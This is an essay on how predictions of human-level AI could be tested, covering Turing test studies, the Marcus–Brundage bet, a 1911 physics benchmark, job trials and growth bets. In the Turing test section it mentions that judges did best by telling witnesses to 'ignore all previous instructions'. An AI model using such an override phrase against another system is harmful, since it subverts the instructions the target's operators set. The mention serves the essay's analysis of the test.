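A single machine that matched humans at every cognitive task would confirm the prediction that machines will eventually do so and refute the prediction that they never will. If no such machine exists by a given date, neither prediction is settled, because someone who believes that machines will eventually match people can say that 2060 was too early, and can say the same again in 2160.

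Both sides can test a claim that includes a date, such as "by the end of 2035", or a conditional claim, such as "language models trained as they are today will still fail at this task with a thousand times as much computing power".

Confirming that a machine matches humans at every cognitive task is hard because nobody can test it on all of them. Random sampling helps, since a machine that falls short of people on 1% of tasks has only a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of passing all 300 randomly chosen tasks. But there is no complete list of tasks to sample from, and a developer who picked the 300 would probably pick ones that suited the machine.

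### How far a result should move an observer

Suppose believers give some result a 60% chance of happening by a certain date, and sceptics give it 5%. Bayes' rule says how a fair observer should respond if it happens:

new odds = old odds × (60% / 5%) = old odds × 12

An observer who starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the believers are right, a probability of 20%, should move to 12 to 4, or 75%, if the result is achieved by the date. If it isn't, the odds are multiplied by 40% / 95% ≈ 0.42, and the probability should drop to just under 10%. Success moves the odds much further than failure because the sceptics had almost ruled it out, while the believers had allowed a 40% chance of failure.

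If both sides had given the result a 90% chance, the factor would be 1 and nobody should change their mind, however impressive the machine looked. The same is true if a sceptic who never gave a number says afterwards that the task didn't require intelligence and that a machine was always likely to manage it, because for all an observer can tell, the sceptic would have said 60% too. If the sceptic did write down 5% beforehand, the result still counts against the view that produced that number, even if the sceptic later reinterprets the task.

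### The Turing test

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes the experiments behind the 2025 result in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Each judge typed to a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. If judges couldn't tell them apart, they would pick the program half the time.

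GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games only when instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When instructed merely to convince the judge that it was human, it won 36%, which was not significantly better than the 23% won by ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a follow-up in which judges had 15 minutes. GPT-5 won 59% of those games and ELIZA won 17%. The longer conversations did not stop judges from mistaking GPT-5 for a human, though the judges were still ordinary people recruited online.

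The judges mostly made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games, and they often chose as the human the witness who made typing mistakes or didn't know things. They did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried this.

A pass can mean that the machine's text is just like a person's, or that the judges miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated the two possibilities using short written answers to questions about stories. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation, typos and length told GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy. GPT-5 was also much better than human judges at telling them apart. Judges' expectations also affect the result. When a language model passed in Finnish, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026)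 attributed the model's advantage partly to judges who didn't believe a machine could write Finnish so well.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made the game harder by having a program imitate one of the researchers in front of friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to distinguish from guessing.

These results should change an observer's view very little. Marcus had dismissed the Turing test by 2014, when Eugene Goostman's supposed pass led him to propose that machines watch a television programme and answer questions about it. Bender and Koller did predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test, but the octopus in their thought experiment gets through small talk easily. After the experiments, Bergen said that passing "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures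 humanlikeness, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The judges' behaviour supports this reading. If Bergen is right, the results mainly show how well machines imitate people in conversation, which is only one of the tasks in dispute.

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a more demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. Judges with that much time could ask for a proof or teach the interviewee a new game, so a pass would be far more informative than one in a less demanding version.

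### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On December 30, 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

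A panel of judges will decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The system for a particular task doesn't have to exist yet, but ten completely separate systems don't count. The list leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

At these odds, the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of succeeding (20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%). Marcus would come out ahead on average at any lower figure, so we can infer much less about his view from his accepting the bet. Each man has also promised to donate his stake to a charity of his choice even if he wins, so the bet is mostly about reputation. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

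The panel hasn't ruled on anything yet, so the last column below is an estimate from the evidence available in December 2026.

| Task | Relevant evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including when to laugh | Sight still causes most of the models' errors on easy questions | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Perhaps within reach by the end of 2025 | Probably feasible |
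| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without inventions | Marcus says models still make things up | Open |
| Master almost any new video game in hours | 81% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games are simple | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Software can check that a case exists, but not that a brief persuades | Open |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Agents complete long software tasks, but not reliably | Open |
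| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Nothing close | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Nothing close | Not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Proofs that settle famous problems, which people had posed | Disputable |
| Turn published proofs into computer-checkable form | Formal versions of several major new proofs | Probably feasible |

The estimate for novels follows Jessica Taylor's view at the end of 2025, in *2025 in AI predictions*, that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but certainly not four of the ten. Marcus himself wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on September 2, 2026, the day before OpenAI released Astra, that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". That claim is now hard to defend for the last task, even though the agreed trial requires the AI to convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The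 papers can rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or close to them.

Marcus is still the favourite because of how the list is put together. Even if AI manages the first six tasks and the conversion of proofs, Brundage needs one more from a prizewinning book, a prizewinning screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human involvement. Prizewinning fiction looks a long way off. *hurtling through 2026*, a check of personal predictions from August, includes a milestone for an original text game that stays excellent for ten hours, and two AI models asked to grade it agreed that it was "pretty clearly not met yet". Brundage's best hope is probably a discovery. The judges might accept the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, but it is only five pages long and may be hard to call "paradigm-shifting".

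A win for Marcus would be strong evidence against Brundage's forecast, which gave that outcome a chance of 9% or less if we take the odds at face value. It would be weaker evidence about AGI, because almost no one could do the last four tasks. Brundage could lose even if a machine matched a typical adult at everything on the list. He would also lose just the same with seven successes as with none, so the panel's ruling on each task will be more informative than who wins.

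### Physics up to 1911

In February 2026, Hassabis proposed training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, Hassabis said, "it's AGI", according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. The test is meant to measure whether a system can invent a theory, as opposed to solving a problem that somebody has already posed.

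A machine given only what was known by the end of 1911 would have a fairly generous starting point. Special relativity was six years old, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. He had also calculated that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory gives about twice as much, so asking the machine for this number would help show whether it had gone beyond the 1911 paper or was only repeating it.

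In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out their consequences, but that it is "structurally incapable" of making the leap to the assumptions themselves. Experimenters could test both claims by giving the assumptions to one copy of a model and withholding them from another. If the second copy succeeded, that would be strong evidence against Zahavy's view. If both copies failed, the model might simply be too weak at physics, and we would learn nothing about its ability to make the leap.

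For now, if a model trained on old text fails to find a new theory of gravity, the likelier explanation is that the model is too weak. There is far less old text than the trillions of tokens that modern models learn from. One of the larger models trained on it, Talkie-1930, has 13 billion weights and a cutoff of 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that it correctly answers 35.6% of a hard set of school science questions, where guessing would get about 25%. The version trained to follow instructions scored 22.6 on knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2.

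A success could also be misleading if text from after the model's cutoff leaked into its training data. A scanned book from 1890 may have a preface from 1960, and a single page about curved spacetime could reveal the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* describes two checks for leaks, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One measures whether the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff, and the other tests whether it can answer questions about them. The results were mostly what one would expect without leaks, but these checks can't rule them out.

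The experimenters can also leak the answer, because they know it. If they run the system a thousand times and pick the one attempt that resembles Einstein's, they have done part of the system's work, so the system would have to choose its own best theory. A cleaner test is to ask present models for new theories and wait for experiments to confirm or refute them. Nobody could leak the answers because nobody knows them yet, but the test could take decades.

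According to the Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test defines superintelligence rather than AGI, because Einstein was so exceptional. He has a point if the standard is a typical adult. Failing the test would then be only weak evidence that a machine falls short of that standard, but passing it would still be strong evidence of an ability that many sceptics think machines lack.

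### Six months in a remote job

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs people are paid to do. A remote job suits this dispute because it needs almost no physical skill. A fair trial would give an AI agent the accounts, manuals and colleagues that a new employee gets, and keep it in the job for at least six months. Managers would judge its work alongside that of new hires, and auditors would look for mistakes that surfaced later.

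The length matters because a short project can't show whether the agent learns the firm's habits or notices work that nobody has assigned. A longer trial is also more likely to reveal rare but serious mistakes. An agent with a 2% chance each week of making a mistake that would get a person fired has a 0.98²⁶ ≈ 59% chance of lasting six months without one.

Some believers have made predictions that such a trial could test. Earlier in 2026, R&D World reports, Brockman expected AGI "within the next couple years" that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. On August 31, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars and got no reply. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2028 as his median date for a more modest job, doing a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing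 missing receipts and emailing people for invoices. Judging by the OpenAI and Google data that Naam collected, AI would probably do badly in a six-month trial today.

Employment figures would be a poor substitute for the trial. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which he gave two reasons why this hadn't happened. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. The first reason is unrelated to what machines can do, and the second shows the risk of drawing conclusions about a whole job from a test of one task.

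Economic growth is an even less direct measure of machines' ability, but it is easy to track, and people have bet on it. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win $240,000 if US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner win $60,000. MacAskill's side needs only a 20% chance of winning to break even. Growth counts only above the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't win the bet. Growth of 15% would be hard to explain unless machines were doing a great deal of human work. But growth could fall short even if machines matched people, because laws, slow construction or reluctant customers could hold the economy back.

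### What a sceptical victory would look like

Sceptics can't prove by waiting that machines will never match humans at every cognitive task, but they can gather increasingly strong evidence for it. They would have to name a class of tasks that people do well and correctly predict that machines will stall below the human level, even as developers add computing power and try new methods. Suppose believers give such a stall a 50% chance of ending in any one year, and sceptics give it 5%. Each further year without progress then multiplies the odds in the sceptics' favour by 95% / 50% = 1.9, which compounds to a factor of about 25 after five years.

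Those years of failure count as evidence only if developers are really trying and the test isn't at fault. Nine months would be far too short, since the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 80% in about that time. Learning on the job, seeing small details in pictures and choosing good research questions are reasonable places to look for a stall. Prizewinning fiction is a worse place to look, because most people can't write it either.

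Sceptics who object only to language models also have to agree on what counts as one. In 2025 Marcus argued that models which write and run code had vindicated neurosymbolic AI, because running code involves explicit symbols. Describing such systems as neurosymbolic is defensible. But if they count as language models when they fail and as hybrids when they succeed, no result could refute the claim that language models alone won't be enough. To test that claim, both sides would have to classify a system before seeing its results.

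A repaired proof of intractability would be more decisive than any stall in progress, because it would cover methods that nobody has invented yet. It would have to close the gap that Guerzhoy found and explain how children manage to learn. Confirming Penrose's physics would also change the argument if experiments showed both that some process in the brain can't be computed and that people use it to do a task. Sceptics currently have neither the proof nor the experimental evidence.

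### Positions that no performance could refute

In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, the statistician William Briggs approvingly quotes the philosopher Edward Feser's objection that the Turing test "cannot distinguish genuine intelligence from a mere clever simulation". Briggs adds that models only say what they are told to say, and that complicated output isn't intelligence. If Briggs's or Searle's argument is right, even doing every job on earth wouldn't prove that a machine is intelligent.

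This isn't a fault if the position is about minds. Whether a machine understands or feels anything may matter enormously, for instance to how people should treat it, and a perfect score on every task might not settle that question. It becomes a fault when someone uses the same argument to predict that machines will fail at law or physics. Briggs's position seems inconsistent, since he claims that code can't be intelligent but also asks for a practical test that critics and enthusiasts could agree on. If a machine passed it, he would have to give up either the test or the claim.

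No performance by a language model would change Deutsch's mind, but a good enough theory of general intelligence would. Bender rejects the term "AGI", which protects her from losing bets that use it, but she could still lose bets worded without it.

Believers can avoid being proven wrong just as easily by lowering the standard. Musser points out that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans after every advance to keep the two apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. In an interview earlier in 2026, Huang said AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also said 100,000 such agents had zero chance of building a company like Nvidia, which is a much better claim to test.
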